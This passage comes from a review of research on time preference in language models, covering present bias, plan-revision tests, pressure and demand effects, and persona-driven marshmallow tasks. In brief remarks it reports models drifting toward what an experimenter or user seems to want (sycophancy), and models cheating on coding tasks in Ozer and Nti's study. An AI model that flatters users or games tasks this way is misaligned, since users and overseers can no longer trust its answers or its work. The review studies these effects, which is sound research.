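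The contradiction is still not a plan revision, because the model has no record of a plan. Putting the earlier answer into the prompt removes the guarantee of time invariance, since the prompt now includes both "$100 today or $120 in a month" and a record of the choice to wait, which question 1 lacked. The model may repeat its earlier choice because of that record. It would then show a static reversal but keep to its plan, like the person with rent to pay. Being asked again might instead lead the model to reconsider and change its answer, even though it had treated the near and distant pairs alike. A static test cannot predict either response, so researchers have to ask question 3 with the earlier answer in the prompt.

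### Tests with a near and a distant pair

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* included a pair of future rewards, as did two other papers. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave a static test to several families of models. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) varied the starting date in part of a larger set of choices. The table compares these three designs with the tests of impatience.

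| Test | When the sooner reward is due | Same gap at two starting dates? | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirby questionnaire | Today | No | None possible |
| Ross and colleagues | Today | No | None possible |
| Goli and Singh | Always in one month | No | None possible |
| Fish and colleagues | Today | No | None possible |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Today | No | None possible |
| *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* | Immediately or far in the future | Yes | Gives the size of the shift instead |
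| Bini and colleagues | Immediately or in the future | Yes | 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the model |
| Tak and colleagues | Today, in 14 days or in 28 days | Yes | Pooled the starting dates |

The first of the three studies covered 20 models available in 2024. The researchers wrote 200 scenarios about managers' decisions and made five versions of each, which gave 1,000 tests of hyperbolic discounting per model. They asked about the near and distant pairs in separate calls, so the model answered each without the other in its context. The model could reason freely before choosing a point on the seven-point scale.

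The score for each test is usually the difference between the two answers divided by the larger of them. A positive score means the model moved towards the larger, later reward when both rewards were distant. The average score was 0.24. GPT-4o mini scored 0.03, GPT-4o 0.22 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B 0.42, while Microsoft's Phi-3.5 had the highest score at 0.80. A simulated model that answered at random scored zero, so random answering alone doesn't explain the positive average.

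These scores don't show how often a model's choice reversed, because smaller shifts also raise them. Under this formula, a move from 7 to 6 scores 0.14, although the model still favours the same option. A move from 4, the midpoint, to 3 scores 0.25, and a complete switch from 7 to 1 scores 0.86. An average of 0.24 could therefore mean that a model switched completely in about 28 per cent of tests and gave the same answer in the rest, or that its answer shifted by about one point every time. Only Phi-3.5 scored so high that its answers must have moved most of the way across the scale in most tests.

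Bini and colleagues do report rates, but for only one question. They adapted it from a 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, which gives the example of someone who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Bini and colleagues asked each model the question 100 times. They classed an answer as rational if it fitted standard economic theory, and as human-like if it departed from the theory in the way most people's answers do, which on this question means reversing the preference.

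| Model | Rational | Human-like |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 93% |

The 100 repetitions measure how consistently a model answers one question, not how often it would reverse with other amounts and delays. GPT-4's perfect score does not rule out a present bias too weak to change that choice. Both scenarios were also in the same prompt, so the model could compare them despite instructions to treat them separately. If the textbook example was in a model's training data, the model might have reproduced either the textbook's rational answer or its description of what people do.

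Gemini 1.5 Pro took both tests, with very different results. It reversed every time on the question from Bini and colleagues, but its average score across the 1,000 management tests was 0.15. Even if every shift in those tests had been a complete switch in the expected direction, the model would have reversed in fewer than one test in five. The amounts, the delays, the business setting and the use of separate calls could all have contributed to this difference. A model's reversal rate on one question is therefore a poor guide to its rate on others.

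Bini and colleagues also compared newer models with their predecessors. Across six questions about preferences, the newer models gave human-like answers about 27 percentage points more often. Only one question was about time, and the other five were about risk and uncertainty, so this increase does not show that reversals became more common.

### Choices that fit no ordinary discount function

Tak and colleagues collected answers that could provide a fuller test. One set of questions used seven pairs of amounts, from $6 or $7 to $40 or $57. The two payments were 14, 28 or 42 days apart. The 14-day gap began today, in 14 days or in 28 days, so each pair of amounts appeared at three distances from the present. The researchers could also use these questions to identify subadditive discounting, because the three 14-day gaps add up to the 42-day one.

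The analysis did not use the starting dates. Tak and colleagues combined this set with another in which the smaller sum was always due today, and estimated the probability that a model would wait:

P(later) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁ × gap + b₂ × premium))

The premium is how much larger the later sum is, as a proportion of the sooner one. The formula has no term for the starting date, so it gives the same probability for a 14-day gap whether the gap starts today or in four weeks. This averages over starting dates and hides any reversals. Comparing the original answers for the same amounts and gap at each starting date would show them.

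The pooled results also show that Qwen3-4B, in its reasoning mode, needed a smaller premium to choose a longer wait. No discount function that falls with delay can produce this pattern, whether it is exponential, hyperbolic or beta-delta, because discounting makes a longer wait require a larger premium. Present bias combined with the pooling doesn't explain it either, because the longest gaps always began today and present bias would have made the model less likely to choose to wait.

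The larger Qwen3-8B needed a bigger premium for a longer wait, with or without written reasoning. But most of the models Tak and colleagues tested, including several reasoning models, did not show the expected relationship between delay and premium. A reversal in one of these models would be hard to interpret as present bias. If a model's willingness to wait doesn't fall as the wait gets longer, moving both dates may change its answer for reasons unrelated to whether the earlier reward is immediate.

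### Consistency tests that leave time out

Other studies have found language models highly consistent, but in a different sense. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 Turbo divide budgets in several kinds of decision, including some about time. Bini and colleagues summarise the result as GPT being more economically rational than people.

The consistency score in such a study measures whether one fixed ranking of the options could explain all the choices. Suppose a model divides money between today and next month, and the exchange rate between the two dates changes with each question. If the model picks division A when it could have had division B with money left over, and later picks B when it could have had A with money left over, no fixed ranking explains both choices. A model that avoids such contradictions gets a high score.

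A high score on this test rules out many kinds of erratic choice but not present bias. A beta-delta agent with β = 0.7 would get a perfect score, because it gives next month's money the same reduced weight in every question and a single ranking explains all its choices. Its inconsistency appears only when both dates move further away, because the weight on the sooner payment then falls too.

Two other tests also did not compare a near pair of rewards with a distant one. Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and found them in fewer than 1 per cent of cases for the largest models. Tak and colleagues found that models obeyed the basic axioms of rational choice more often when they reasoned before answering.

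Economists also use "preference reversal" for cases where a person's ranking of two gambles depends on whether they are choosing between them or pricing them. For example, a person may choose a 90 per cent chance of $10 over a 10 per cent chance of $80, but put a higher price on the second gamble. Researchers reported this kind of reversal in four frontier models in 2026, but it is not evidence of present bias because it involves no delay.

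## How much do pressure, wording and earlier turns change the answers?

One sentence about being under pressure can make a language model several times less patient, and the effect is much larger if the model has already answered the same questions. Goli and Singh found that GPT-4's patience varied with the language of the prompt. Later experiments kept the payments the same while changing the wording, the situation or the earlier conversation.

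### The Kirby questionnaire under pressure

Some criminologists believe that low self-control is a lasting trait that explains much crime. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) looked for an equivalent in language models. In September 2026 they gave Kirby's 27 choices to seven models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus. They assigned no persona and mentioned no user to choose for, so the models answered as themselves.

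Each model answered the questionnaire 30 times in each of five conditions:

- **Baseline:** the 27 choices alone, in a fresh conversation.
- **Strain:** a fresh conversation in which the researchers told the model that it had failed several times, that each failure had drawn criticism, and that it was frustrated.
- **Pressure:** a fresh conversation with a sentence that began "Think that you are under pressure" and requested "honest responses for the same questions".
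- **First answers:** the 27 choices alone, at the start of a longer conversation.
- **Follow-up:** the pressure sentence in that same conversation, after the model's first answers.

The researchers shuffled the items every time, and made the immediate reward option A in half of the trials and option B in the rest. In half of the trials they also multiplied all the sums by 1.3. Scaling the sums makes memorised answers less useful but leaves each item's indifference rate unchanged, because the rate depends only on the delay and the ratio between the two sums.

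At baseline, the models' median k ranged from 0.0003 to 0.006. A reward would lose half its value after a delay of about nine years for the most patient model and about five and a half months for the least patient. All seven models were more patient than Kirby's participants who did not use drugs, whose k was 0.013.

| Comparison | Change in k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Strain against baseline | × 1.4 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
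| The same, without same-letter answer sets | × 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| Pressure against baseline, both in fresh conversations | × 2.8 | 2.2 to 3.6 |
| Follow-up against first answers in the same conversation | × 12.6 | 9.7 to 16.6 |
| Follow-up against pressure in a fresh conversation | × 4.5 | 3.5 to 5.7 |

In some answer sets, the model gave the same letter, "A" or "B", for all 27 items. The immediate rewards all had the same letter within a trial, so these sets get either the highest or the lowest impatience score possible, even though the model may only have been repeating a letter. Once Ozer and Nti removed the 44 same-letter sets, the strain scenario had no clear effect. Removing them may also have discarded some real answers, because a model that sincerely chose to wait on every item would have produced a same-letter set. Ozer and Nti do not report the same check for the pressure sentence.

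For example, for a model with a k of 0.0016, a delay of 625 days halves a reward's value. An average rise in k under pressure would shorten that delay to about 220 days in a fresh conversation and 50 days in a follow-up. The delay for Kirby's participants was 77 days, so under pressure the model would count as less patient than people only in the follow-up.

In fresh conversations, the effect of pressure came mainly from Qwen, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude Opus, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet showed no change. If those three did not change at all, the other four must have risen about sixfold on average to produce the overall figure of 2.8. Ozer and Nti write in their discussion that pressure made every model discount more steeply, which contradicts their results for fresh conversations.

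Follow-ups may sway even the three models that held steady in fresh conversations. Of the 209 conversations with a follow-up, answers moved towards money today in 87 per cent and the other way in 1.4 per cent. At most 120 of these conversations were with the four responsive models. Even if answers moved towards money today in all 120, they must also have done so in at least two thirds of the conversations with the three steady models.

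### Demand effects

Ozer and Nti conclude that a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer. In the longer conversations, the models' first answers were no different from the baseline and changed with the follow-up, so the longer conversation did not itself make the models impatient.

The design does not show which part of the follow-up caused the additional 4.5-fold rise, because no condition repeated the questions without the pressure sentence. The rise could come from the repetition or from the visible contrast between a question without pressure and one with it. It could also come from the wording, because asking for "honest responses" to "the same questions" after a first set of answers suggests that those answers were not honest. The sentence carries no such hint in a fresh conversation, where there are no earlier answers.

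Experiments on people have the same problem. In 1962 the psychologist Martin Orne described "demand characteristics", the cues participants use to work out what an experimenter expects. Cooperative participants may then act as expected. If an experimenter asks people to choose between two payments, tells them to imagine being under stress and asks again, most of them can guess that the stress is supposed to affect their choice. To avoid this, researchers often give the two versions to different people, so that nobody can compare them.

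Starting a fresh conversation does the same for a model. On this view, the 2.8-fold rise is a better estimate of the effect of pressure, and much of the 12.6-fold rise is a demand effect. The 2.8-fold rise may also include a demand effect, because a model that reads "under pressure" just before choosing between money now and money later may give the answer expected of people under pressure. The strain scenario avoided the word "pressure" and had almost no effect, which fits this explanation, although the two texts also differed in other ways.

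An earlier pilot by Ozer and Nti shows a simple demand effect. They asked models in ordinary chat applications whether they wanted one candy now or three in two days. All 13 that answered chose to wait. The researchers then told the models that they were under pressure and did not want to wait, and all 13 switched. Ozer and Nti draw no conclusion from this, because the prompt had stated the preference it was meant to measure.

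A person may go along with an experimenter out of politeness or a wish to be useful. Ozer and Nti point to research on sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human ratings to move their answers towards what the user seems to want. This tendency could lead a model to go along with an experimenter even if it has no wish to please.

### Telling a model to be future-oriented

Mazyaki and colleagues made the demand explicit and measured how well models complied. They gave 12 models from six companies a list of eight choices between 20 cents in four weeks and a payment in one week, which fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the last. Each model had to reply with only the number of the first question at which it would wait.

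A model that answers "5" chooses 17 cents in one week over 20 cents in four weeks, but chooses the 20 cents over 16 cents in one week. It therefore values the later payment at between 16 and 17 cents in one week, a discount factor of 0.80 to 0.85 over three weeks. Both payments are always in the future, so the task cannot detect present bias.

The researchers told each model to be future-oriented in some trials and present-oriented in others. They define a model's manipulability as the difference between its average discount factors under the two instructions. Discount factors on their scale run from 0.62 to 0.95, so the largest possible difference is 0.33.

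Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, which both work through a problem before answering, came close to that maximum. Their counterparts DeepSeek-chat and Grok-3, which are not classed as reasoning models, did not adapt in this way, and some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Since the models could return only a number, those without a separate reasoning stage had to find their switching point without writing out any steps. Some of the failures may therefore reflect difficulty with the list rather than a fixed attitude to time.

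Tak and colleagues found a similar contrast in decisions that were mostly about risk. Emotional prompts often had little effect on choices unless the model reasoned first. With reasoning, the effects could be extreme. Qwen3-4B, for example, almost never gambled when told to feel fear, whatever the odds. Reasoning also made models' choices more coherent, so a model whose choices are coherent under one prompt may still choose differently under another.

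A high manipulability score is not necessarily a fault. A model that becomes patient when a user asks for patience is following an instruction, which is why Mazyaki and colleagues want assistants to score high. A low score is harder to interpret, because a model's average answer can fail to follow the instruction whether its individual answers are stable or scattered. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer in every trial. GPT-4o and the smaller Llama 3.1 gave such scattered answers to the same question that the researchers compare them to random number generators.

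The list is also too coarse to distinguish between ordinary levels of patience. A chooser with an interest rate of either 5 or 100 per cent a year would wait for one extra cent. The 16 models in *EconEvals* would all have given the same answer if they had applied their rates here.

The human comparison cannot show how closely these results resemble human behaviour. In their abstract, Mazyaki and colleagues promise a benchmark against a sample of human decision makers, but they neither describe such a sample in the text nor give figures for it. They list comparative data on real human behaviour as a task for future research.

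Their appendix includes a few cases in which the researchers repeated the list without mentioning pressure. DeepSeek's switching point moved from question 7 to question 5, and Qwen3's from question 5 to question 4. Both changes are towards patience, whereas those in Ozer and Nti's follow-ups were towards impatience. Two exchanges are weak evidence, but they don't support the idea that repetition alone makes models impatient.

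### What a model has already said

A test of plan revision puts an earlier choice in the prompt, and that choice can change the next answer regardless of the payments. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured this kind of influence in 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters.

He used pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess physically demanding?" There were 3,600 pairs, covering 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. Armstrong wrote the first answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and changed nothing else. He then compared the model's answers to the second question:

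coupling = log-odds of "Yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after a first "No"

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Yes" to the probability of "No". Coupling is positive when the first answer shifts the second toward the same answer, and negative when it shifts the second toward the opposite one. In 21 of the 22 models, changing the first answer changed the probability of "Yes" as the second answer by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In the remaining model, the small Qwen3-0.6B, the change was 71 points.

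The direction depended on the model's training. In three models trained only to predict text, coupling was positive for 63, 74 and 93 per cent of pairs. In versions of the same models trained to follow instructions, the shares were 44, 52 and 48 per cent.

Negative coupling isn't always inconsistent. Someone who calls chess a sport may reasonably deny that it is mainly a hobby. But in a later release of Qwen3-4B, the share of pairs with positive coupling was 12 per cent when the prompt cast the model as an adult answering a survey and 81 per cent when it cast the model as a helpful assistant. The questions were the same, so the logical relations between them cannot explain the difference.

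Armstrong also found that the models' internal activity differed between having answered "Yes" and having answered "No" in much the same way across topics. Removing that shared component left at most 17 per cent of the coupling in any model. A recorded decision to wait for $120 might influence the next choice similarly, but Armstrong did not test this. His questions were about opinions and facts, not payments over time, and he inserted the first answers instead of letting the models produce them.

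Suppose a model without present bias takes the $100 over the later $120 in 30 per cent of trials, whatever the date, when the prompt contains no earlier answer. A researcher then includes in the prompt the model's earlier choice to wait, and tells the model that the $100 is available. The model will take the $100 in only 12.5 per cent of trials if this record cuts the odds of doing so to a third, and in 56 per cent if it triples them. It would seem to keep its plans in the first case and abandon them in the second, even though it values the two payments the same in both.

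The control is a model with the same record that answers the same question again while both payments are still a month further off. Switching would suggest present bias only if it happens more often when the $100 becomes immediate than it does in this control.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, eight older models could claim one point and stop, or continue towards two points at the end. They claimed early in 14,025 of 84,540 runs, about one in six. Most runs gave the model a persona, so this rate doesn't show how often models claim early without one.

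None of the standard discounting models predicts stopping late in the task, even though it looks like giving in to temptation. The single point is immediate at every step while the two points keep getting closer, so an agent that was willing to wait at the start has even more reason to wait near the end. Small random lapses would be enough to produce many of the early claims. A model with a 1 per cent chance of stopping at each step would stop in 18 per cent of runs.

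The reasons the models wrote before stopping also changed with the step. In the first six steps, 43 per cent of the reasons mentioned impulse or craving. In the last six, only 16 per cent did, while 20 per cent mentioned fatigue or boredom. Since a program does not tire between steps, this shift may come from changes in the prompt text.

### Is k a trait?

In people, k is stable enough over a year for psychologists to treat it as a trait. This means that those who are more impatient than others on one occasion tend to be more impatient on the next as well, even if their answers change.

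The models' baseline scores could have met that standard. The least patient of the seven had a median k about 20 times that of the most patient, and a model that scored consistently across 30 shuffled questionnaires would have a well-defined k for that prompt. But the follow-up raised k by a factor of 12.6, which is most of the difference between the most and least patient models. Pressure in a fresh conversation changed k in four models but not in the other three, so it altered the differences between models as well as the average. Ozer and Nti therefore describe a model's k as a state that responds to the situation.

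Some of these changes may be larger than measured. The lowest k the Kirby scale can record is 0.00016, so if a model's true k starts below that, the scale understates the rise.

According to *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, characterising a model's choices requires fitting a discount function, comparing the result with people, and assessing stability across contexts. A discount rate (k) estimated from one prompt applies only to that prompt. It can be used to compare two models that received the same words at the same point in a conversation, but not to claim that one of them is more patient in general.

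Even a stable k would not establish how a model acts when it has a task to do. In a separate part of Ozer and Nti's study, models' stated willingness to take shortcuts did not predict how often they cheated on coding tasks.

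## What happens when a model is asked to play an impatient person?

Language models usually become less patient when a prompt gives them an impatient character. In one waiting task, nearly all of the impatience disappeared when the researchers removed the character. This effect is useful to economists who want to use models as stand-ins for people, but it reveals little about how a model chooses without an assigned character.

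### Homo silicus

Economists often reason about *homo economicus*, an imaginary person who pursues a goal rationally. They give this person resources, information and preferences, then calculate what he or she would do. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) proposes using *homo silicus*, a simulated human subject, in the same way. A researcher describes a person and a situation in a prompt, then runs the model to see what it chooses.

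Some researchers argue that a model trained on human text is an implicit model of the people who wrote it. That text includes accounts of people haggling, reviewing purchases and explaining their decisions, as well as theories and experimental results from social science. Both kinds of text describe impatience, so the model could draw on either when it plays an impatient person. Because developers also train the model to follow instructions, it will play whatever person a researcher describes.

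Horton and colleagues tried the approach on five published experiments, none of which concerned choice over time.

| Situation | What the researchers told the simulated people about themselves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A shop raises the price of snow shovels after a storm | Their political views | Left-leaning characters found the rise less fair than right-leaning ones |
| A player chooses how to share money with another player | That they care only about fairness, the total or their own payoff | Choices nearly always followed the stated aim |
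| An official splits a safety budget between cars and highways | Their views on road safety and whether they own a car | All five models leaned towards the existing split |
| A person values boxes of money, with or without risk | How good they are at maths | Characters who were "very bad at math" made typical human errors |
| An employer hires a dishwasher under a minimum wage | Nothing | Models hired more experienced workers at higher pay |

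In the game about sharing money, models that weren't given a character to play did not make the same choices as people, even though the original paper was almost certainly in their training data. Llama 3 70B tended to be selfish, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to maximise the total.

Because the models followed instructions to play a character, Horton and colleagues could build a more realistic sample by searching for the mix of characters whose combined choices came closest to those of the human participants. For GPT-4o, the best mix was 53 per cent selfish, 37 per cent concerned with the total and 10 per cent concerned with fairness. They then gave the mixed samples new two-stage games. The average squared error was 0.094, about half the 0.182 for models without characters.

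Horton and colleagues want to learn about people, not language models, so for their purpose it doesn't matter that the prompt supplies the preference. They expect researchers to check the results against human data. They also warn that a short description, such as a person's age and sex, may produce a caricature because the model has to guess how those traits affect the choice. On this view, it is safer to tell a model how much it values the future than to tell it that it is two years old. All three authors have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts their simulation code, and Horton advises Anthropic.

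### What else changes when a prompt changes

In an experiment on people, researchers try to change one thing and keep everything else constant. Gui and Toubia argue in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) that this often fails with simulated people, who are described only by the prompt. The model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out, and what it fills in may depend on the detail the researcher changed.

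They demonstrated the problem with 40 supermarket products, setting the price of each at 11 levels from zero to twice the normal price. When they asked GPT-4o mini to fill in what the customer had paid last time, it gave higher figures if the current price was higher. At higher prices, it also assumed that a competing product cost more and that the original product had longer left before it expired. In a real experiment, changing today's price can't alter what a customer paid last time.

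Gui and Toubia then asked whether the customer would buy the product, and put the same question to about 1,000 people in the United States. People bought less as the price rose. The simulated customers bought more at first and then less, even when the researchers left out the price of zero. This may be because a very low price suggested that the product was close to its expiry date.

The same thing could happen with choices over time. A researcher who raises the later payment from $120 to $1,000 wants to change only the amount, but the model may also treat the offer as less trustworthy. A prompt that describes the chooser as a heroin user may change the person's assumed income, debts and health as well as their patience. Any rise in k would then combine these effects.

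Gui and Toubia found that specifying customers' demographic traits in the prompt made simulated demand more realistic but did not solve the problem. Mentioning a competitor's price creates a new problem because it draws attention to something that real shoppers often ignore. Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model how the experiment is designed, which improved the results for every model they tested.

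That remedy is risky in a study of impatience. Ozer and Nti's follow-ups suggest that models change their answers when the prompt reveals which contrast the experimenter is making. If the prompt reveals that the study compares heroin users with other people, a model can easily infer who is supposed to be less patient. Its answers may then match the human result only because they repeat what it has learned about that result.

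Horton and colleagues accept that models fill in missing details, but see this as a limit on how far a result generalises. If a researcher assigns prompts at random, any average difference in the answers is still an effect of the change in wording. They add that people fill in missing details too, and give their hiring experiment as an example. Imposing a minimum wage raised the hired worker's pay by about $1.30 an hour when the prompt did not mention the usual wage, and by about $2 when it gave the usual wage as $12. A human employer might also guess the usual wage from what the applicants ask for.

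This reply is more convincing for assumptions about the situation than for assumptions about the person. Human participants may also wonder why a later payment is so large. But their age, debts and past purchases stay the same whichever question they get, while a simulated person's can change with the question. A prompt can specify only some of a person's details.

### Short-sighted agents trained on GPT-4's answers

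In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 in an early attempt to produce impatience on purpose. They wanted realistic short-sighted agents for economic simulations. The standard method, reinforcement learning, trains an agent by trial and error to maximise its total reward, with later rewards discounted exponentially. Such an agent can be impatient, but it never reverses its plans. It is also hard to know which discount factor would suit a two-year-old.

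Coletta and colleagues had GPT-4 play the person instead. They collected 10 answers for each situation and trained a small neural network to choose each option about as often as GPT-4 had.

In a version of the marshmallow test, GPT-4 played Janice, a child who could have one candy now or two candies in two hours. At age two Janice took the single candy, at three she sometimes took it and sometimes waited, and at five she waited. A conventional agent would also take the single candy if its discount factor for the two-hour wait were 0.3, because two candies later would be worth only 0.6 of a candy now.

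Coletta and colleagues consider this consistent with research showing that children's ability to wait develops markedly at about three or four. But the match is loose, partly because their main results use a two-hour delay, and they noticed that GPT-4 was more inclined to wait when the delay was 15 minutes, as in the original experiment. The 1970 study they compare it with also had only 32 children. Most did not wait when they could see the treats, but about 75 per cent did when the treats were out of sight. The prompt did not specify whether Janice could see the candy.

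Coletta and colleagues also tried to reproduce procrastination. In their scenario, a student who loves films has four days to write a report and must miss a film on the day they write it. The films get better each day, so writing later means missing a better film. GPT-4 played students with different grade averages and named the day each would write. Students with lower grades wrote later, as the researchers expected from research on real students. But they had told GPT-4 that grades measure commitment to academic work, which largely revealed the expected result.

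The design also could not separate present bias from impatience. Coletta and colleagues give the four films values of 1, 2, 4 and 7 when they train a conventional agent for comparison. With these values, three different students would behave as follows:

| Student | Plan on day 1 | Day the student writes |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.4 per day | Day 4 | Day 4 |
| Naive beta-delta, β = 0.4, δ = 1 | Day 2 | Day 4 |
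| Sophisticated beta-delta, β = 0.4, δ = 1 | Day 2 | Day 2 |

On day 1, the naive student compares a loss of 1 from missing today's film with a discounted loss of 0.8 from missing tomorrow's, and decides to write tomorrow. The student revises the plan for the same reason on days 2 and 3, and ends up writing on day 4. The exponential student cares so little about later films that they plan from the start to write on day 4, and they keep to that plan.

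GPT-4 named only the day on which the student would write, so we can't tell from its answers which student it was playing. A researcher would have to ask for the student's plan on day 1 and then ask again each day to find out. We can't tell from the neural network's answers either, because it only copies GPT-4's.

### A heroin user's answers to the Kirby questionnaire

Kirby's questionnaire allows a more direct comparison, because real heroin users have answered the same 27 questions. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports how two small Qwen3 models answered them when playing a heroin user.

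| Respondent | k by default, or for people who did not use drugs | k for heroin users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.0041 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.0025 | 1.6 |
| People | 0.013 | 0.025 | 1.9 |

In relative terms, the heroin persona changed the models' patience by nearly as much as real heroin users differed from people who did not use drugs. But both models stayed far too patient. A delay of 40 days halved the value of a reward for real heroin users, while the halving took 244 and 400 days for the two models playing heroin users. The simulated heroin users were three to five times as patient as the real people who did not use drugs.

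This makes it difficult to build a realistic sample by mixing characters, as Horton and colleagues did for the sharing games. A mix of default characters and simulated heroin users will always be too patient, because both characters are more patient than either group of real people. Playing a heroin user seems to shift the models' choices in the right direction, but from an unusually patient starting point.

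The models may have learned the direction of the change from research on this questionnaire. The increase may also be less precise than it looks, because the scoring is coarse and a few changed answers could move a model to the next value of k.

### Twenty minutes with one marshmallow

Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, gave agents many chances to give in. Each run imitates a 20-minute wait, and every minute has the same steps:

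1. The researchers' program tells the agent how many minutes have passed.
2. The agent writes down a thought that takes its character into account, such as being 75 and craving sweets.
3. The agent can put questions to itself, up to a limit. In half of the runs it must do so.
4. The agent replies with exactly "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow".
5. If the agent eats, it receives one point and its run ends. If it waits, the next minute begins.

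An agent that lasts to the end receives two points.

The researchers described each agent as a child, an adult or a senior, or gave no age. They also described it as craving sweets, liking them or being neutral about them, or said nothing about its taste for sweets. The agents worked in groups of six, and in half of the groups they could see what the others had done. Together with the rule on questions, this made 64 combinations. The researchers ran 50 groups for each combination, for a total of 19,200 runs, all with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

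About 76 per cent of the agents waited to the end. 12.5 per cent ate at the first opportunity, and they made up more than half of the agents that ate at all.

Manakina and colleagues then estimated how each condition affected the risk of eating in a given minute, among agents that were still waiting:

log(h / (1 − h)) = baseline for that minute + effects of the agent's conditions

Here h is the probability of eating in that minute, and h / (1 − h) is the odds. Each effect is an odds ratio, the number by which a condition multiplies the odds. For example, if an adult has a 0.1 per cent chance of eating each minute, an odds ratio of 66 gives a child a chance of about 6 per cent. Over 20 minutes, roughly 2 per cent of the adults and 70 per cent of the children would eat.

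The same three researchers, Bogdanov and colleagues, ran the task on eight models in the companion study. The table compares the odds ratios.

| Comparison | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Eight models together |
|---|---|---|
| Child against adult | 66.3 | 8.65 |
| Senior against adult | 7.55 | 5.60 |
| Craving sweets against neutral | about 33 | 3.8 |
| Craving sweets against no stated attitude | 5.3 | 4.2 |
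| Compulsory against optional questions | 1.42 | 1.10 |
| Alone against seeing the other agents | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The character that agents were given affected whether they waited far more than anything else did. More agents waited to the end when the researchers left out the character's attitude to sweets, and even more waited when the researchers left out the age instead. When both were left out, almost 100 per cent waited, whether or not they could see one another. The companion study found the same across its eight models.

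The overall figure of 76 per cent therefore depends on which characters the researchers chose. Only one in 16 combinations of age and attitude left both unstated.

Manakina and colleagues expected compulsory self-questioning to help agents wait, but 74 per cent waited when they had to question themselves and 78 per cent when questioning was optional. The researchers suggest that the questions may focus attention on the temptation at the first decision. In experiments on children, thinking about how a treat tastes also shortens waiting. For a language model, a simpler possible explanation is that each question adds text about a child or a sweet-lover deciding whether to eat, which may make the model play the part more strongly. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and the effect was small across the eight models.

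### The reasons the agents gave

Agents wrote down their thoughts before they ate, and Bogdanov and colleagues sorted the reasons they gave by type. Two of the researchers read 100 reasons and settled on seven categories, and Gemini 3.0 Flash then classified all 14,025. The two researchers checked a sample of 200 and agreed closely with Gemini (kappa = 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The team left out 245 reasons that fit no category.

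| Reason for eating | Share |
|---|---|
| Impulse or craving | 37.4% |
| Weighing costs and benefits | 34.4% |
| What the agent should or may do | 12.8% |
| Fatigue or boredom | 10.6% |
| What other agents did | 2.5% |
| Misunderstanding of the rules | 1.6% |
| A special opportunity | 0.8% |

The child and senior characters both ate much more readily than adults, but each gave the kind of reasons that readers might expect of someone that age. Among children that ate, 54 per cent of the reasons were about impulse or craving and 12 per cent were about costs and benefits. Among seniors, the figures were 19 per cent and 64 per cent.

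The models also differed in the reasons they gave for ending early. Claude 3 Haiku cited costs and benefits for 72 per cent of its early endings, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cited impulse or craving for 59 per cent. Bogdanov and colleagues treat these reasons as text that accompanied a choice, not as evidence of what caused it.

In the study of Gemini alone, the odds of eating were 22 per cent lower when the agent could not see its peers, but the study of eight models found no detectable difference.

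The larger set of runs probably includes the Gemini runs, since both papers report exactly 15 invalid runs and almost the same number of Gemini agents that ate. If it does, the other seven models must on average have shown no such effect, or a slight effect in the opposite direction. The companion study would then not contradict the Gemini result, but it would show that the result doesn't generalise.

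Seeing other agents did change the reasons the models gave. When other agents were visible, 5 per cent of reasons referred to what they had done, compared with none when the agent was alone. Agents mentioned fatigue or boredom in 13 per cent of reasons when alone and 8 per cent when they could see others.

### Plan revision or obedience?

Bogdanov and colleagues call eating the marshmallow a failure, but their prompt allows the agent to eat it at any time. If they tell the agent it is a child who craves sweets, eating may be the most faithful way to follow the prompt. The researchers acknowledge that differences between characters may reflect "prompt-induced objectives rather than intrinsic model traits".

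Most of the Gemini agents that ate did so at the first decision, before they had made a plan they could revise. Those that ate later had chosen to wait in earlier minutes, but each "I wait" applied only to that minute. The researchers never asked the agents in advance whether they would last the full 20 minutes.

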